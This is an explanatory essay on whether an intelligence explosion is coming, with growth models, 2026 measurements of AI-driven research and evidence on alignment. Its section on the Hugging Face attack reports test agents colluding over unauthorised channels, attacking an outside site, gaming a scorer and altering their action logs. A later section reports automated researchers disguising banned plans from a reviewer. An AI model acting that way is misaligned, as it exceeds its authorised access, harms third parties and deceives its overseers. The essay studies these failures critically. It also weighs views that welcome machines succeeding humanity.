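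Wars, taxes and careless heirs have often broken up great fortunes on Earth, but fortunes in space might last much longer. Trammell and Patel warn that owners could move their machines to space to escape taxes, because no country has jurisdiction there. Introducing their essay, Patel predicted that the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up controlling all the galaxies.

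A small head start could decide who owned most of the galaxies within reach. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a Dyson swarm could launch small probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies in about six hours, so whoever controlled the swarm for a day could reach them first. Once the expansion of space had carried those galaxies out of our reach, nobody on Earth could tax their owners or take the galaxies back.

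According to Astral Codex Ten, most versions of this future would be fairly benign. The Milky Way has more than 80 million stars for each of the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires. The rich would need people to fill their worlds. They might compete for settlers by offering good living conditions, or they might populate the worlds with their own descendants. Those descendants could be roughly equal to one another, and the poor who stayed on Earth would become a tiny fraction of humanity.

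Competition for settlers protects people only if the rulers want settlers and the settlers can leave. If machines did the work, rulers might want very few people, and a settler who could not afford a starship could not leave. The descendants' equality is not very reassuring either. Measured inequality would be low because the people left out would be too few to affect the figures.

Space settlement could still make poor people on Earth richer. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, wages fall when machines compete with people for land and energy. Space has an enormous supply of energy, and if the owners of that energy sold some of it cheaply, everyone on Earth could live well even while a few families owned nearly every other star. But those families would decide who could settle there and what rights the settlers would have.

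## The case that no singularity is coming

The forecasts of extinction, abundance and settled galaxies mostly depend on machines improving until they far surpass people. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts that AI may approach human intelligence, but denies that machines would then improve themselves quickly enough, and for long enough, to become far more intelligent than people. Rendall and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, list his paper among what might be the strongest arguments against one.

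### When self-improvement runs away

Economists have an equation for the growth of technology, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply to AI. Let A be the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and R the research effort that goes into improving it. In a simple version,

dA/dt = A^φ × R^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their discoveries, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. Better tools raise φ, and using up the easy ideas lowers it.

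While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. In Good's loop, better AI also does more research. If R rises in proportion to A, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(φ + λ), and the growth rate, (dA/dt)/A, is proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1). This rate rises as technology improves if φ + λ is above 1, and falls if it is below 1.

| φ + λ | Each doubling of A, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
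|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Takes 41% longer | About 23 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 1 year |
| 1.5 | Takes 29% less time | About 16 days |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three years and five months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so growth would keep speeding up until something outside the equation stopped it.

Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* amounts to φ + λ = 2 once the machine does most of the work of improving itself. According to Thorstad, intelligence in that model doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. He thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population and found that it would become infinite by 2026.

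### Why ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, and those that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. A field that has made many discoveries has used up many of its easy ones, which lowers φ. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder for any researcher.

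But falling research productivity shows only that φ is below 1, and an explosion depends on whether φ + λ is above 1. In Thorstad's own example, computer chips, capacity doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, or more than 21 times in all. Research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much effort, or just over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. When growth is steady, that ratio equals λ ÷ (1 − φ), so a ratio above 1 means that φ + λ is also above 1. If research effort had risen in proportion to chip capacity, chip progress would have been explosive.

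Thorstad has a better argument for doubting that effort would rise in proportion. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects an AI to be twice as clever when it runs on twice as many chips. It is less serious for the equation, which depends on how much research gets done, because a laboratory with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of its AI even if none of them is cleverer. Those copies will double the amount of research only if they can do every part of it.

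### How one task can hold back the rest

Suppose AI makes nine tenths of a research project instantaneous and leaves the remaining tenth as slow as before. The project then runs only ten times as fast, however much the AI improves. The slow part might be a judgement that only people can make, an experiment that needs scarce chips, or the construction of a factory.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, presents a model of such bottlenecks that he developed with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. Research consists of many tasks, and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. Each year machines take over a fixed fraction of the tasks that people still do, and the researchers move to those that remain. Technology ends up growing at the rate

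g = (c + s) ÷ (1 − φ),

where s is the growth in the number of researchers and c is the boost from concentrating them on fewer tasks. Automation makes growth faster in this model, but the growth stays steady.

If machines take over the last task, however, research effort rises with the number of machines, and growth can explode as long as φ is above zero. But if one essential task still needs people, and their number is fixed, effort eventually stops rising. An explosion would then require φ alone to exceed 1. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates well below 1 for industries from farming to semiconductors.

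A bottleneck can still allow a great deal of change. If people were needed for only 1% of the work, research could run up to 100 times as fast. Thorstad is right that energy, materials and the size of atoms must eventually stop growth, but that doesn't show growth would stop near the human level.

Jones points out that 150 years of automation, including electricity, engines and the internet, have not raised growth in American income per person above about 2% a year. He suggests that these inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI may do the same for a while. In work with Christopher Tonetti, he finds that computing has made up only a few percent of GDP since 1985. Computers spread everywhere, but their prices fell so much that their share of the economy stayed small. However, no machine in this period could do every research task, so this history cannot show what would happen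 once machines could do them all.

### Adoption takes longer than invention

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society, but over decades, as electricity did. A laboratory can invent a method long before anyone turns it into a useful product, and people and organisations then need time to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them, which took about 40 years. Hospitals and courts have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly, because mistakes there can ruin lives.

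Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power to affect the world. People decide what a system may control, and they can restrict and monitor it without making it less capable. This is a good reason to doubt that a breakthrough would transform hospitals or the economy overnight. It is a weaker reason to doubt Good's loop, because an AI company can use its own system for research as soon as it is ready.

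In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress could accelerate in "narrow" abilities, such as writing code and improving algorithms, while "broad" abilities useful in the rest of the economy lag behind. Computers can check code and proofs quickly, so AI gets fast feedback on them. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Success at such a task is weak evidence that AI could run a hospital, though a narrow system might discover methods that improve its broad abilities.

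### What the laboratories measured in 2026

AI systems took over a growing amount of AI research in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a test in which AI has to reproduce published results from the papers' code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test fifteen months later. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its own researchers, Claude did better 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

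In September Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading a quarter of the work doesn't mean that the work goes a quarter faster. Human review of the code has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which is the kind of bottleneck that Thorstad and Jones describe.

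The most direct evidence is METR's estimate in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research. In the system card, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic said it believed internal use had not accelerated the company's overall progress that much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objected that Anthropic could not say this with confidence after METR's report. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, although Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. His objection seems fair, because an estimate of 1.9 that could be as high as 3 doesn't settle whether development has sped up twofold.

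Surveys of staff are weaker evidence. METR warns in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A laboratory can double its speed without starting an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the company added no more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and multiply three quantities:

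1. **The return to research.** They estimate that both software efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1.
2. **The effect of efficiency on ability.** They estimate this at 6.5 from the relation between computing power and index scores.
3. **The effect of ability on research effort.** This is the share by which effort rises when AI gains one point on the index.

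The product exceeds 1 if each point adds more than about 15% to research effort. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's best models gained 16 points. If its engineers were right that AI had made them four times as productive, each point added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% a point.

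They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger. An average over 16 points could hide a much larger effect from the latest models. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite one estimate that software efficiency is rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If so, with effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the engineers' estimate. The calculation therefore gives the sceptics some support about the present but does not rule out an explosion in the next few years.

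Other evidence in the paper favours the sceptics. Better algorithms may work only with more computing power, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centres in the first three months of 2026. Some technologies also have limited room for improvement. Software that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. AI might therefore bring spurts of rapid progress that end when it runs out of easy improvements.

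The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because the trend has not flattened. This is weak evidence, since fast growth often looks unstoppable until shortly before it slows, as world population growth did.

### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

If a singularity is improbable, the attention it gets may draw money and effort away from other problems. Thorstad says the idea helped shift charitable giving from global health and development towards preventing catastrophes caused by AI. In the podcast episode *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he argues for concentrating on poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. Other critics point to biased algorithms and lost jobs. Talk of godlike machines can also make AI companies' products seem more powerful than they are.

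One reply is that people can worry about distant dangers without worrying less about present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments published in 2025. People who read about AI's existential risks became more worried about those risks, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. These results are a better reply to the claim about public concern than to Thorstad's complaint about money, because a charity cannot spend the same dollar on both malaria nets and alignment research.

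The case for spending on AI safety also does not require much confidence in an explosion. Jones thinks AI may take decades to change the economy, yet he finds it easy to justify spending about $100 billion, a third of 1% of US output, on reducing its risks. Some safety policies could also reduce harms that do not depend on a singularity. Independent inspection of AI systems could uncover discrimination as well as dangerous abilities, and limits on the power of AI companies could protect workers as well as help humanity survive. The criticism is strongest when funds are fixed and an expensive precaution would help only if a singularity were near.

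### What slower change would leave of the other forecasts

Extinction would be less likely if AI improved quickly but not explosively. Several systems would probably develop side by side, and people would have more time to notice failures and respond. Thorstad adds that killing everyone is very hard, since even the deliberate use of all existing nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction through hacking, money and persuasion, without godlike intelligence, has to show how those could kill everyone. But machines could surpass people after decades of steady progress, and their goals would still be hard to control. People might also gradually hand decisions over to machines until they could no longer take them back.

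People alive today could still gain a great deal. Almost all the growth in Anthropic's extreme scenario comes from automating office work, which doesn't require an explosion in discovery. Cures would also arrive, but too late for many people who are now old or ill. Kurzweil's hope of escaping death from around 2030 would be the least likely to come true. Thorstad notes that slower progress also weakens the case for paying to have one's brain preserved, because the company storing it would have to stay in business for longer.

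The absence of a singularity would hardly limit expansion through the universe. By Ord's figures, a thousand-year delay would put only about one part in 5 million of the reachable galaxies out of range. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would still work if its self-copying machines took centuries to develop.

Ordinary automation can increase inequality without a singularity, though bottlenecks would protect some workers. Jones observes that when machines do most of a job, the people who do the rest can still earn high wages, as radiologists do. People whose whole job disappeared and who could not learn the remaining work would not have that protection. Growth would also be slower than in a singularity, leaving less new wealth to compensate them.

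## Can superintelligence be kept on humanity's side? The evidence so far

Whenever machines surpass people, much will depend on whether people can control the machines' goals. AI systems can now work alone for hours, which gives them opportunities to misbehave. Their behaviour in 2025 and 2026 provides some evidence about whether such control is possible, though all of it comes from systems much weaker than a superintelligence.

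### What each side predicts

Yudkowsky and Soares would predict that systems trained to earn rewards will pursue them in unintended ways, and that this will become harder to detect as the systems improve. Developers would remove only the failures they could see. LeCun and other optimists would predict that failures appear early, while they do little damage, and that engineers fix them one by one. They would also expect the fixes to carry over to larger models and AI to take on more of the repair work.

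Both sides expect today's systems to misbehave sometimes and researchers to reduce the kinds of misbehaviour they can measure. One bad incident or one successful repair is therefore weak evidence for either side. More useful evidence would show whether systems hide what they do and whether repairs also work on problems they weren't designed for.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some tasks were accidentally impossible,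 and agents with those tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active on the shared message board, more than 90% took part. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

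OpenAI had not asked for this cooperation, so the incident supports the claim that training gives developers only loose control. It also looks like instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the agents were only trying to pass a test but sought allies, information and access to other people's computers.

The evidence about concealment is mixed. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the records of their actions, and about 7% did so in small ways. In every case the investigators saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. They also didn't disguise their reasoning, so the investigators could read their plans. This is reassuring about these agents, but it may not last, because they seem to have assumed that the scorer would ignore their reasoning. A system that expected people to read its reasoning would have a motive to disguise it.

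The Hugging Face attack counts against the optimists' prediction that developers will catch failures early. METR reports OpenAI's account that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising parts of OpenAI's systems after the attack ended. Either nobody noticed the early signs or nobody acted on them in time. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". But the attack killed nobody, and the agents would have had less reason to cheat if the test had not included impossible tasks.

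Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had only six days at OpenAI for the investigation. The company set the dates they could examine and could redact what they published. There were so many records that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read them. They also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier called for exactly that kind of inquiry, to find out whether misbehaviour could be traced to particular training runs and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. Without those answers, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the agents had a deep-seated tendency to cheat or a flaw that a modest change in training would fix.

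In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. As optimists would hope, OpenAI caught the failure before release and gave up revenue because of it. But this was another failure to stay within limits, more than two months after the attack.

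### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an encouraging test of whether AI can repair AI. The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it on a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five standard tests, and the agents used the scores to choose what to try next. The agents were not allowed to train the small model to imitate a stronger one. The researchers also rejected any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or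 following instructions.

A model might learn to pass particular tests without improving in general, so the researchers kept one test for each failure hidden from the agents. The model trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on all ten hidden tests. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always held in longer conversations where an auditing program tried to provoke bad behaviour.

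Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150. But the comparison favours the agents, because they could test and improve their ideas, while the researchers got one attempt. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, some of which would have been high by luck.

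The last test was closer to what a laboratory would need. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is promising for the plan to have each generation of AI align the next, but Sonnet 5 was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

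The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted a method to get a higher score by chance, but in some they tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI system that reviewed it. None of the reported results came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring.

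### What a passed test is worth

People learn little from a test that a dangerous system would also pass. Suppose researchers think a new system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that a safe one would always pass. If a dangerous system would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system is safe from 50% to 91%. If a dangerous system can recognise tests and would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that probability only to 53%. The second case becomes more likely as systems get better at recognising tests.

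Even honest test results cannot rule out rare failures. If 1,000 independent tests find no failure, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. A system that did a million tasks daily could still fail almost 3,000 times a day. Most of those failures might be harmless, but the argument that AI could cause extinction is about systems for which one failure could be enough. The estimate also applies only to situations like those tested, and no test can safely give a system a real chance to defeat humanity.

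Researchers also already knew how to measure the ten failures. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research instead involves judgements that are hard to check, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a system is safe. Even if no AI sabotages the work, people and machines might overlook the same error and become confident in a system that is not aligned. Errors could build up if each generation of AI aligns the next. With a 5% chance of a serious unnoticed error at each of eight handovers, the chance of at least one is about 34%, provided the errors are independent and no later generation corrects them.

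The experiment with ten failures weakens the claim that alignment methods cannot keep up with AI progress, at least for problems with a clear score. It is much weaker evidence that people will recognise the problems that matter in a superintelligence. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive a long period of further training on other tasks, which is how developers make models more capable.

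### How likely researchers think each outcome is

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and analysed 1,580 answers. The researchers had all published at leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% of those invited responded, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

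The main question asked how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. For the 2023 survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers. The doubling of the median probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone who answered 10% might put the chance of extinction alone at 1%.

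Researchers also gave considerable weight to good outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked them to divide 100% among five long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to extremely bad (such as human extinction). Good outcomes seemed more likely than bad ones to 68% of respondents. But 48% of this group, or about a third of all respondents, also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

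Forecasts of specific harms give a different picture. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records at predicting world events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, with a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

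| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | An AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, 2026 | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage in one event, by 2050 | 62% |
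| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same | 70% |

Superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts about the smaller disaster, so the worry is not limited to people who work on AI. But a disaster that kills 50 people is far from extinction, and some forecasters thought smaller disasters would make governments act before a larger one happened. Superforecasters also expected faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they predicted that by 2028 AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours, two years earlier than the experts expected.

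The word "catastrophic" also covers very different events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. A million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The experts judged that practical precautions would reduce the number of risks above 10% to five.

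### Why the median hides the disagreement

Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more. A median doesn't show this spread, since it would be 10% whether everyone said 10% or half said 1% and half said 19%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked experts and superforecasters about extinction by AI before 2100, the middle 90% of nonzero answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

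Hanania concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". A reader replied that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction should lead to much the same policy, since either is far too high. Either risk does justify spending heavily on safety, but the argument is less convincing about whether to build superintelligence at all, because that depends on how the risk compares with the gains.

The answers also depend on who responds and how the question is worded. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate before the discussion was between 40% and 60%, even though the question closely followed the one AI Impacts had asked. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. The estimates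 are therefore good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but they don't reliably show how large it is.

Some well-informed people became more worried in 2026. Paul Christiano had argued that a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by sparing people. He now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He considers the risk from today's models low but says researchers have no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

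Researchers' views on the pace of AI development may also have shifted. In December 2024, 34% preferred faster development and 34% preferred slower. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of researchers, so the incidents of 2026 may not explain the whole difference.

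### Where the chains of reasoning part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Language models broke each argument into premises and sorted these into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. The study then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else.

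Causes and forecasts made up 39% of the premises, the same share as facts, but they accounted for 66% of the root disagreements, compared with 19% for facts and 11% for values. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. Optimists replied that there is no credible path to one soon, or that a designed machine would lack the drives that people evolved.

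The method has weaknesses. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and speakers left about two fifths of their value premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. But two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. A separate project in which opposing experts argued for months also found that the experts disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

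Koçak and colleagues illustrate the split with LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to grow gradually and countermeasures to keep pace, as they have with earlier technologies. He thinks people's own AI assistants will block other AIs' attempts to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more, with no second chance.

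Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee safety. That does not make disaster likely, since most bugs are not fatal. LeCun's defence works only if the protecting AIs are as capable as the attackers and stay on people's side. But in July, most of the active agents joined the attack instead of resisting it. Those agents came from one company and probably shared many tendencies, so assistants from several independent developers might do better.

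### What would change each side's mind

Pessimists would have reason to reconsider if developers repeated the conditions of July with a much more capable model and it reliably reported that its task was impossible instead of cheating. There would also need to be good evidence that the model could not tell it was in a test. Repairs that survived long further training would also weaken the pessimists' case. So would a result in which automated researchers, without being told what to look for, found flaws that people had hidden in a model, because that would be evidence about unknown failures as well as familiar ones.

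Optimists would have reason to reconsider if cheating kept returning in subtler forms after each fix, or if systems began to hide their plans from people as well as from automatic scorers. Collusion between an AI and the AI monitoring it would especially weaken LeCun's case, because his defence depends on machines checking one another. A sudden jump in capability would also weaken his case, because four of his other disagreements with Yampolskiy depend on whether progress is gradual enough for safety measures to keep up.

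## Would it be a loss if machines outlived us?

LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether machines will kill everyone, but both would regard that as a disaster. Some other leading AI researchers would welcome a machine civilisation as humanity's successor. Critics of this view think the worst outcome would be for people to die and machines with other aims to then take over the rest of the universe.

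### Why some researchers welcome succession

The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Mind Children* (1988), expected machines to match human intelligence within forty years. People pass on genes and a culture stored in brains, libraries and computers. That culture still needs humans to maintain it. Once machines can repair, build and improve themselves, Moravec argued, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will have "lost the evolutionary race". He called the machines humanity's "artificial progeny" and denied that this future would be oblivion. He also thought people could live well during the change, and his later book *Robot* proposes ways for humans to live comfortably in a fully automated economy, according to *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*.

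In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Marvin Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research, expected a gentler transition, in which doctors would replace worn-out organs and then, piece by piece, the brain. He cited experiments in which people retained no more than about two bits of information a second. At that rate, everything a person learned in a century of studying twelve hours a day would fit on a compact disc. He thought artificial brains could hold far more and think a million times faster. He wrote that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children", and saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them".

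If doctors replace a person's brain piece by piece, as in Kurzweil's merger of people and machines, and the result is still the same person, nobody has died. This argument doesn't apply to machines that a company builds separately while people die out. Minsky uses the word "children" for both the merged people and the separate machines.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI through rewards, thinks power will inevitably pass to machines or to people enhanced by them. He gave four reasons in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025): no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, so nobody can stop the process; researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works; they won't stop at the human level; and the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time.

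These premises support a forecast of disempowerment more than one of extinction, but predicting an outcome doesn't show that it would be good. Sutton has other reasons for welcoming it. He thinks building a mind would be a triumph because people have tried to understand their own for thousands of years. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of stars and the origin of life. He also thinks humanity's record is poor enough to make change attractive. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he warned against keeping AI in an inferior position.

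Sutton said that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring. Patel objected that kinship would not be enough reason to hand AIs the future, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand it to them. He suggested giving AI good values, much as parents teach children honesty without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone shares, but agreed that change should be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his forecast that succession is inevitable, because change is voluntary only if people can refuse it.

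The economist Ted Chu goes further in *What Is the Singularity?* (2014). He writes that trying to maximise human happiness runs against the "will" of the universe, in which our species has only a transitory role. But a trend in the universe doesn't show that it has a will, or that people have a duty to advance the trend. The universe has also been cooling for billions of years, and few would say that people ought to help cool it.

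### Christiano's question about good successors

*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 post in which Paul Christiano asked when an AI that doesn't share human aims would still be morally valuable. Many people feel they should be happy for AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do. In a passage quoted in Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Christiano traces this feeling to a comparison with children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare AI with a corporation. An automated PepsiCo could spread through the universe maximising its profits, but it isn't obvious that this would be worth anything.

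An AI might deserve decent treatment without being a good successor, just as people shouldn't torture a deposed tyrant but don't have to give him back his throne. Sutton's concern about inferior status is therefore a reason to take the interests of AIs seriously, if they have any, but not to give them control of the future.

Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even if people knew how to build an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. People who keep control can hand it over later, once they know more, but they probably couldn't take it back from a superintelligence. By Ord's figures, waiting would also lose little on a cosmic scale.

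This advice assumes that people can wait. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described AI development as passing the torch to systems whose goals may differ from ours. He thought competition was the main cause of the danger, because nobody can go slowly while others hurry.

### Three views of human extinction

In 2025 the philosopher Émile P. Torres divided views about human extinction into three groups. Torres separates going extinct, the process in which people die out, from being extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Almost everyone agrees that the process is bad if it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short, but the three groups differ on the state that follows.

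Equivalence views hold that the only bad thing about extinction is how it happens. Further-loss views add that the absence of humans afterwards is bad, either in itself or because of what the world then lacks. Pro-extinctionist views hold that a world without humans would be better than one with them. Suppose a catastrophe kills more and more people over a week. All three groups usually agree that it gets worse with every death. When the last person dies, an equivalence theorist thinks it stops getting worse, a further-loss theorist thinks it suddenly becomes much worse, and a pro-extinctionist thinks things start to improve.

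If a superintelligence killed everyone, equivalence theorists would call it the worst possible catastrophe, since no other could kill as many people. Knowing that nobody would come after them might also cause the victims a despair that ordinary disasters do not. But equivalence theorists would not object if the superintelligence used honest arguments to convince everyone to stop having children, and humanity died out over 120 years. Torres holds the equivalence view, with qualifications, and doubts that AI will kill everyone.

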